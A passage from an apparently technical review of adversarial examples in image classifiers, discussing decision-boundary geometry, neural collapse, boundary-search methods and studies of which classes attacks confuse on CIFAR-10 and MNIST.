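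Nobody can measure superposition directly in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis estimated it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that is trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries in a large learned list of features. The rebuilt activations were more accurate for adversarially trained ResNet18s than for standard ones, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, leaving fewer features to pack into the network, and reports that the dropped features had more interference than the ones it kept.

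Evidence from CIFAR-10 complicates this account. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to estimate how many features a layer effectively represents. In a ResNet-18, adversarial training cut this number by up to half in the early layers but raised it as much as fourfold in the deep ones, which are closest to the class directions. Across their experiments, adversarial training reduced the number of features in small networks with hard tasks and increased it in large networks with easy tasks. The two findings may be compatible, since Gorton and Lewis's ResNet18s had to distinguish ImageNet's 1,000 classes and probably had too little capacity. For CIFAR-10, though, a robust network may not have less overlap in the layers that matter most for class pairs.

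### From an angle to a distance

None of these papers calculates how much nearer a small angle between two classes brings their boundary. The linear distance formula gives an answer for a simple case. Suppose that all class directions have the same length L, that there are no constants, and that a picture's h lies exactly along the direction of its own class y, at a distance r from the origin. If θ is the angle between w_y and w_k, then

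gap between the logits = rL(1 − cos θ) = 2rL sin²(θ/2)

‖w_y − w_k‖ = 2L sin(θ/2)

distance to the boundary = r sin(θ/2)

A smaller angle narrows the gap but also reduces the rate at which a perturbation closes it. The gap shrinks more than the rate does, because it depends on the square of the sine. The similar weights that Bai and colleagues found for related classes therefore bring the boundary closer, at least for a picture typical of its class.

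| Cosine of the two directions | Angle | sin(θ/2) | Compared with equal spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1/9 (ten equally spaced classes) | 96.4° | 0.745 | |
| 0 | 90° | 0.707 | 5% nearer |
| 0.2 | 78.5° | 0.632 | 15% nearer |
| 0.5 | 60° | 0.500 | 33% nearer |

*Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) reports the arrangement in the first row, observed in networks trained long after they had stopped making mistakes on their training images. In the last layer, the images of each class gather around a single point, and the class directions spread out until every pair has a cosine of −1/(C − 1), where C is the number of classes. Papyan and colleagues point out that all pairs of classes are then equally likely to be confused.

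### Room for one close pair

The CIFAR-10 networks with a bottleneck of ten come close to equal spacing. Their mean interference, which is the average absolute value of the cosine, was 0.12, compared with 0.11 for equal spacing. Any preference for cat↔dog in these class directions must therefore come from small deviations. The similarity between training runs suggests that these deviations are repeatable.

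An average of 0.12 can still hide one fairly close pair. If ten directions of equal length cancel out when added together, as they do under equal spacing, their 45 pairwise cosines always add up to −5. In the arrangement below they still do, and the mean interference is exactly 0.12:

| Pair | Number of pairs | Cosine | sin(θ/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat and dog | 1 | 0.20 | 0.632 |
| cat or dog with another class | 16 | −0.15 | 0.758 |
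| two other classes | 28 | −0.10 | 0.742 |

For a typical cat in this network, the dog boundary is 17% nearer than any other. An attack with a limited perturbation size would often reach "dog" and no other class. But the network can't have several such pairs. If automobile–truck and airplane–ship also had cosines of 0.2, the mean interference would be about 0.14, clearly above the measured value.

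The class directions are much less evenly spaced on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. With a bottleneck of 100, the mean interference was 0.05 for the ResNet-50 and 0.04 for the MLP-Mixer, compared with 0.01 for a hundred equally spaced classes. Many pairs of related classes can therefore be closer together than other pairs, so counting adversarial mistakes on CIFAR-100 would test the idea that the arrangement shapes attacks better than counting them on CIFAR-10.

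### Pictures that lean towards another class

Class pairs can arise even when the class directions are equally spaced, because real pictures need not lie exactly along their class direction. Take ten equally spaced directions of length 1, and a cat picture whose h is 0.8 times the cat direction plus 0.2 times the dog direction. Its logits are 0.78 for "cat", 0.11 for "dog" and −0.11 for every other class. The denominator is 1.49 for every boundary, so the dog boundary is 0.45 away and the others are 0.60 away. The small dog component therefore makes the dog boundary 25% nearer than the others, a larger effect than that of a cosine of 0.2 between class directions.

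*Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023) gives some reason to expect such leanings. It examined a ResNet-18 trained to classify CIFAR-100 images into broad groups and found that the last layer still separated some of the finer classes within a group, in a way that depended on how similar those classes were. Similarity between images can therefore affect the last layer even when the training labels don't reflect it.

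Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, attacked networks trained on CIFAR-10 whose class directions were nearly equally spaced. Untargeted PGD with a budget of 8/255 fooled the networks on every training picture they had classified correctly. On average, the attacked pictures that received a given wrong label lay in nearly the same direction as ordinary pictures of that class. Some wrong labels were much more common than others, even though the class directions gave no reason to prefer them. The published counts are totals for each label, so this imbalance may reflect classes that attract errors from many others rather than specific class pairs. Even before the attack, test pictures of the same class did not cluster around a single point, so individual test pictures had more room to lie closer to one wrong class than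 another.

All the distances in these examples are measured in the last layer, but an attacker changes pixels. The earlier layers may turn one small pixel change into a large movement towards "dog" and another of the same size into a small movement towards "ship". In the artificial task, the matrix W_e determines how changes to the input move the last layer's representation, and it is the same for every input. In a deep network, this relationship varies from picture to picture, so the angles between class directions can't show how large a pixel change would get a particular picture of a cat labelled "dog".

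## Measuring the boundaries around individual images

Measuring how far a picture lies from each wrong class requires searching among altered versions of that picture. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, did this for 100 CIFAR-10 test pictures, ten from each class. They found a boundary close to every picture in at least 50 different directions. In one network, adversarial training made the classes beyond those boundaries more varied, which seems to contradict the evidence that adversarially trained networks mainly confuse similar classes.

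### A search in perpendicular directions

The search first looks for the shortest perturbation that gives a picture any wrong label. It then looks for the shortest one that is perpendicular to the first and also gives a wrong label, then for one perpendicular to both, and so on. At step m it minimises

1 / L(x + δ_m) + κ · ‖δ_m‖

where L is the loss for the true class and κ sets how heavily length counts. The result must have a wrong label and valid colour values, and δ_m must be perpendicular to every earlier perturbation. There is no target class. The lengths are upper bounds, because the search may miss a shorter perturbation.

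The toy classifier from the first section illustrates the perpendicular rule. Its input (1.5, 1) lies 0.35 from the dog boundary, so the first direction leads to "dog". Moving at right angles to that direction leaves the gap between the cat and dog logits unchanged, so the second direction cannot lead to "dog" and instead reaches "ship" at a distance of 1.89. The search therefore finds two nearby classes, although an attack with a budget below 1.79 can only produce "dog".

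In a linear classifier with ten classes, each direction would rule out one wrong class in this way, so the search would end after at most nine directions. On CIFAR-10, the search found 50 directions for every image, probably because the boundaries curve enough for it to reach the same class again in a new direction.

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues had already counted perpendicular directions for handwritten digits, using a gradient-based shortcut. They found about 44 per digit on a small fully connected network, of which about 25 also fooled a second network. However, they clipped the altered pixels to the valid range, which changes the directions of the perturbations. When Paiton and colleagues checked this method on 100 digits, no two perturbations were still exactly perpendicular, so the counts don't measure the number of perpendicular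 directions.

### How the distance grows

The next table shows how many of the 100 pictures had a boundary within a given distance in the first, second, fifth and tenth directions. The counts are calculated from the accuracies that Paiton and colleagues give for two ResNet-50s. Distances are Euclidean, with colour values from 0 to 1. A perturbation of length 0.25, spread evenly over a picture, changes each value by only about 1/255.

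| Network and distance | 1st direction | 2nd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard, within 0.1 | 46 | 34 | 17 | 12 |
| standard, within 0.25 | 98 | 95 | 92 | 89 |
| adversarially trained, within 0.5 | 28 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| adversarially trained, within 1 | 60 | 40 | 28 | 19 |
| adversarially trained, within 2 | 97 | 94 | 85 | 81 |

The distance to the boundary grows fastest over the first few directions and more slowly after that. On the standard network, 89 images still had a boundary within 0.25 in the tenth direction. A person starts to notice the changes around the 20th direction on the adversarially trained network, but only beyond the 50th on the standard one.

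Paiton and colleagues also tested 100 random mixtures of the directions for each picture, and the boundary was usually close in those mixed directions too. This result covers only mixtures that reached a boundary at valid colour values. Among the larger mixtures, as few as 40% did so on the standard network and 60% on the adversarially trained one.

Paiton and colleagues repeated the measurements on a much larger architecture, a WideResNet-70. With standard training, the boundaries were nearly the same distance from the images in both architectures. With adversarial training, they were farther away in the WideResNet, but this difference was much smaller than the one between standard and adversarial training. The curvature of the boundaries followed the same pattern, and adversarial training made them flatter in both architectures. They conclude that the training method matters more than the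 architecture.

Two designs are a narrow basis for that conclusion, especially as both are residual networks. In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) compared plots of decision boundaries and found that changing the architecture visibly changed the boundaries, while repeated training runs of one architecture gave similar ones. The two findings are compatible because the boundaries of two networks can lie at the same average distance from the images and still be in different places.

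### The classes beyond the boundary

Each of the 50 directions ends in a wrong label, so the search also yields a list of the classes near each picture. Paiton and colleagues summarise these lists with entropy, a measure of how evenly the labels are spread. If q_k is the share of the labels that belong to wrong class k, the entropy is

H = −Σ q_k log q_k

The entropy is zero if every direction leads to the same class and highest if all nine wrong classes are equally common. The maximum is 2.20 with natural logarithms and 3.17 with base-2 logarithms. Paiton and colleagues don't say which base they used.

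| True class | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, adversarially trained | WideResNet, standard | WideResNet, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| airplane | 1.70 | 1.81 | 1.83 | 1.84 |
| automobile | 1.01 | 1.26 | 1.47 | 1.44 |
| bird | 1.72 | 1.59 | 1.69 | 1.63 |
| cat | 1.56 | 1.97 | 1.53 | 1.41 |
| deer | 1.41 | 1.98 | 1.55 | 1.80 |
| dog | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.49 | 1.61 |
| frog | 1.12 | 1.51 | 1.23 | 1.38 |
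| horse | 1.63 | 1.78 | 1.65 | 1.95 |
| ship | 1.74 | 1.39 | 1.78 | 1.77 |
| truck | 1.79 | 1.88 | 1.68 | 1.79 |

On the ResNet-50, adversarial training made the nearby classes more varied for every class except bird and ship. Paiton and colleagues take this as evidence that adversarial training makes the classes near an image depend less on similarity of meaning.

The WideResNet results support this only weakly. Entropy rose for six classes and fell for four, which could easily happen if training had no effect. Cats fit the pattern least well, since their entropy rose from 1.56 to 1.97 on the ResNet-50 but fell from 1.53 to 1.41 on the WideResNet. Each figure is based on only ten pictures, so a few unusual cats could change it substantially.

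For this measure, the architecture seems to matter about as much as the training. Adversarial training changed the entropy of a class by 0.28 on average on the ResNet-50 and 0.12 on the WideResNet. Switching between the two architectures changed it by 0.11 with standard training and 0.20 with adversarial training. The claim that training matters more holds for distance and curvature, but not clearly for the classes near an image.

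The perpendicular rule may also account for some of the increase. When a boundary is flat, finding one direction into a class rules out that class for later directions, so the search has to move on to others. Because adversarial training flattens the boundaries, it could increase the variety of labels without bringing any new class closer. One could test this by repeating the count without the rule, for example by measuring the shortest distance to each of the nine wrong classes.

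### Varied neighbours and sharper blocks

Bai and colleagues found that attacks on an adversarially trained network almost never made it classify vehicles as animals, and that the division between the two groups was sharper than on a standard network. If adversarial training makes the nearby classes more varied, one might expect a less sharp division.

The two results can both be true, partly because entropy doesn't depend on which classes the directions lead to. Suppose that 60% of the directions around a cat lead to "dog" and 5% to each of the other eight wrong classes. The entropy, using natural logarithms, is 1.50. If training changes this to 20% for each of the five other animals, the entropy rises to 1.61 because the labels are more varied, but the division between animals and vehicles is sharper because the share of vehicles falls from 20% to zero.

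This can't be the whole explanation, because the search also found animal classes around vehicle images. If it had found only the three other vehicle classes, the entropy could have been at most 1.10 with natural logarithms or 1.58 with base 2. On the adversarially trained ResNet-50, airplanes scored 1.81 and trucks 1.88, which is above the limit for whichever logarithm Paiton and colleagues used.

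The remaining difference between the two results comes from how far each study searched from the image. Bai and colleagues recorded where an attack limited to a fixed distance ended, while Paiton and colleagues followed 50 directions with no limit on length. An animal class that first appears in the 30th direction counts as much towards the entropy as the class just across the nearest boundary, but an attack limited to a small distance will never reach it. The 50 directions also extend much further on an adversarially trained network than on a standard one, so the entropy table compares a wide neighbourhood with a narrow one. If both networks were measured within the same distance, the adversarially trained one might well have fewer classes nearby.

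The networks were also trained differently. Paiton and colleagues used networks trained to resist perturbations of Euclidean length 0.5, whereas Bai and colleagues trained theirs against changes of up to 8/255 in every colour value, which can add up to a length of 1.74. A proper comparison would need the label and length of every direction on a single network. Counting only the directions up to a given length would then show whether a truck's neighbours are mostly vehicles at first and become mixed further out.

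### A direction that comes from the data

If networks confuse the same classes because of the images, it should be possible to find a direction across the boundary without using any network. Tramèr and colleagues did this for handwritten 3s and 7s. They averaged all the pictures of each digit, subtracted one average from the other, and moved every picture in the direction of the other digit's average. With y = +1 for one digit and −1 for the other, the perturbation is

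δ = ½ · (average of class +1 − average of class −1)

r = −ε · y · δ / ‖δ‖

They used perturbations of length ε = 4, enough to turn 16 pixels from black to white. Some of the altered images contain a faint trace of another digit, but a person can still read them easily.

Their theorem gives conditions under which this shift must make a model misclassify some pictures. It treats the model as a feature map φ, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, followed by a linear classifier with weights w. Half the difference between the two class averages in feature space is called δ_φ. The first requirement is that w points at least partly along δ_φ, with the cosine Δ of the angle between them much larger than the model's error rate.

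The second requirement is that shifting the pixels moves the features mostly along δ_φ too. To state it exactly, Tramèr and colleagues split the movement into a part along δ_φ and a part perpendicular to it:

φ(x + r) − φ(x) = α · δ_φ + β · δ_φ^⊥

The condition is then

average of (−yα) ≥ 1 + ((1 − Δ) / Δ) · average of |β|

With Δ = 0.5, each unit of sideways movement requires an extra unit of movement towards the other class. With Δ = 0.8, it requires only a quarter of a unit. The theorem guarantees only that the shift fools the model on some pictures, so the measured accuracies are more informative:

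| Model | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Accuracy on shifted digits | Δ | Second requirement met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 | yes |
| quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 | yes |
| fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 | yes |
| convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 | no |

One perturbation per class, computed from the pictures alone, lowered the accuracy of three different kinds of model to or below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. The three models' boundaries must therefore face in roughly similar directions near these digits, and the data must be at least part of the reason.

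The convolutional network was the most resistant, though it still misclassified 24% of the shifted digits without meeting the condition. Most of the evidence on class pairs comes from convolutional networks. In a version with all ten digits, Tramèr and colleagues changed each pixel by 0.3 according to the sign of the difference between two class averages. This reduced accuracy to 2% on the linear model and 66% on the convolutional network.

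The method also worked on data other than images. The researchers applied it to a collection of Android apps, some of them malware, changing on average fewer than 10 of each app's 1,000 yes-or-no features. Accuracy fell from above 94% to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a neural network.

They did not try photographs. The average of many 3s still looks like a 3, but cats appear in so many poses and settings that their average has no clear outline. A shift between the averages of cats and dogs may therefore have much less effect on a CIFAR-10 network. The digit experiment shows that data can set the direction of a boundary that several models share, but it doesn't establish that this is why classifiers confuse cats with dogs.

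### A task where the mistakes do not transfer

Tramèr and colleagues also built a task in which two accurate models are both easy to fool but not by the same images. They started with the 3s and 7s, on which more than 60% of adversarial images transferred between a linear and a quadratic model. They then changed two pixels in the middle of each picture so that the pixels had opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s.

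The product of the two pixels identifies the digit perfectly. A quadratic model can multiply pixels, so it learned to rely on this product. A linear model can only add weighted pixel values, so it can't use these two pixels to tell the digits apart. If both versions of each pattern are equally common, each pixel averages zero for both 3s and 7s, so the difference between the class averages is also zero at those pixels.

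Ordinary adversarial images still fooled the linear model, and images made by changing the signs in the middle fooled the quadratic one, but neither kind fooled the other model. The researchers had to combine the two perturbations to fool both.

The example is artificial, but it shows that accurate, vulnerable models trained on the same data do not always share their adversarial images. The data had two patterns that could be used to tell the digits apart, and each model's design determined which it used.

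### All 45 boundaries between digits

Both studies look for boundaries near individual pictures. In *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Karimi, Derr and Tang (2019) instead chose two classes and collected many points along the boundary between them. Their method, DeepDIG, trains one network to alter pictures of class s slightly so that the classifier labels them t, and a second to alter the results so that the classifier labels them s again. Each picture then has two similar versions on opposite sides of the boundary. DeepDIG repeatedly halves the line between them until it reaches a point where the probabilities of s and t differ by less than 0.0001.

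The two trained networks are necessary because a straight line between ordinary pictures often runs through other classes. Karimi and colleagues paired random automobile images with random bird images and ran the halving search on two CIFAR-10 classifiers. The search found the boundary between the two classes only 12% to 14% of the time, and otherwise landed in a third class. DeepDIG succeeded 71% to 74% of the time, so automobiles and birds do share a boundary in these classifiers.

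They measured how complicated a boundary is by drawing lines between pairs of boundary points and counting how often the label changed along each line. A winding boundary would produce more changes than a flat one. The count includes changes to a third class as well as changes between s and t, so it partly reflects how many classes are nearby.

Karimi and colleagues applied this measure to the boundaries between all 45 pairs of digits in a small convolutional network. Of the boundaries between 0 and the other digits, the one with 9 was the most complicated and the one with 5 was the simplest. They find this reasonable because 0 and 9 both contain a loop. But the ranking doesn't predict which mistake an attack will produce, because a complicated boundary can be farther from most images than a simple one.

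The 45 measurements come from that one network. Karimi and colleagues write that other networks gave similar results, but they don't report those results. For each dataset, they directly compare only two networks, on a single pair of classes. For the digits 1 and 2, the label changed 3.7 times per 100 points in the convolutional network and 1.8 times in a fully connected one. For automobiles and birds, it changed 3.5 times in a ResNet and 3.8 times in a GoogLeNet. DeepDIG therefore can't show whether two networks agree on which pairs of classes have the most complicated boundaries, or on where the boundaries are.

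### What a confusion matrix can show

A confusion matrix of adversarial mistakes contains much less information than any of these measurements. At best, each entry records which boundary the attack reached first, and only if the attack stops there. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, computed boundary points for a network that separates ships from airplanes. One picture lay 0.178 from the boundary, but an ordinary attack with a budget of 0.5 ended 0.494 away. Going too far can't change the wrong label when there are only two classes, but with ten, the attack could pass through "dog" and end in "frog", and the matrix would record only "frog".

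Another of their images was 2.14 from the boundary, too far for the same attack to succeed. A confusion matrix would count it as a correct answer, just as it would an image 0.51 away. The distances varied so widely that ships and airplanes could easily differ in their typical distance from the boundary between them, as the distance explanation of the ship→airplane asymmetry requires.

The matrix also doesn't show what the rest of a class's region is like. A large connected region can evidently have its boundary close to the pictures inside it, so a boundary close to nearly every cat doesn't imply that the cat region is thin or broken into fragments. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, found no sign of such regions on ImageNet. They joined four pictures with the same predicted label into a loop that stayed within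 the class, then tried to fill the loop with a surface of points that all had that label. Judging by a check at sample points, they succeeded with all 6,000 loops, 1,000 for each of six networks. Some of these points may not be valid pictures, because the method allows colour values outside the normal range.

Nor do matching matrices mean that two networks have the same boundaries. The made-up distances below are for one picture of a cat:

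| Network | Distance to dog | Distance to frog | Distance to ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1.80 |
| B | 0.30 | 1.50 | 0.40 |

An untargeted attack that stops at the first boundary gives "dog" on both networks. If every cat had these distances, the cat rows of the two matrices would be identical. Targeted attacks with a budget of 0.5 would reveal the difference, because they could also reach "frog" on network A and "ship" on network B. The two dog boundaries may also lie in different directions from the image, even though both are 0.30 away.

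Tramèr and colleagues measured how closely the boundaries of real networks match. In the direction of an adversarial image, the boundary of a standard digit-classifying network lay an average of 1.64 from the original image. The boundary of a second standard network was 0.32 from that boundary, and the boundary of an adversarially trained network was 0.63 from it. These gaps are small enough for a somewhat larger perturbation to cross both boundaries, which explains why many adversarial images transfer between networks. But the gaps are still 20% and 38% of the distance from the original image to the first boundary.
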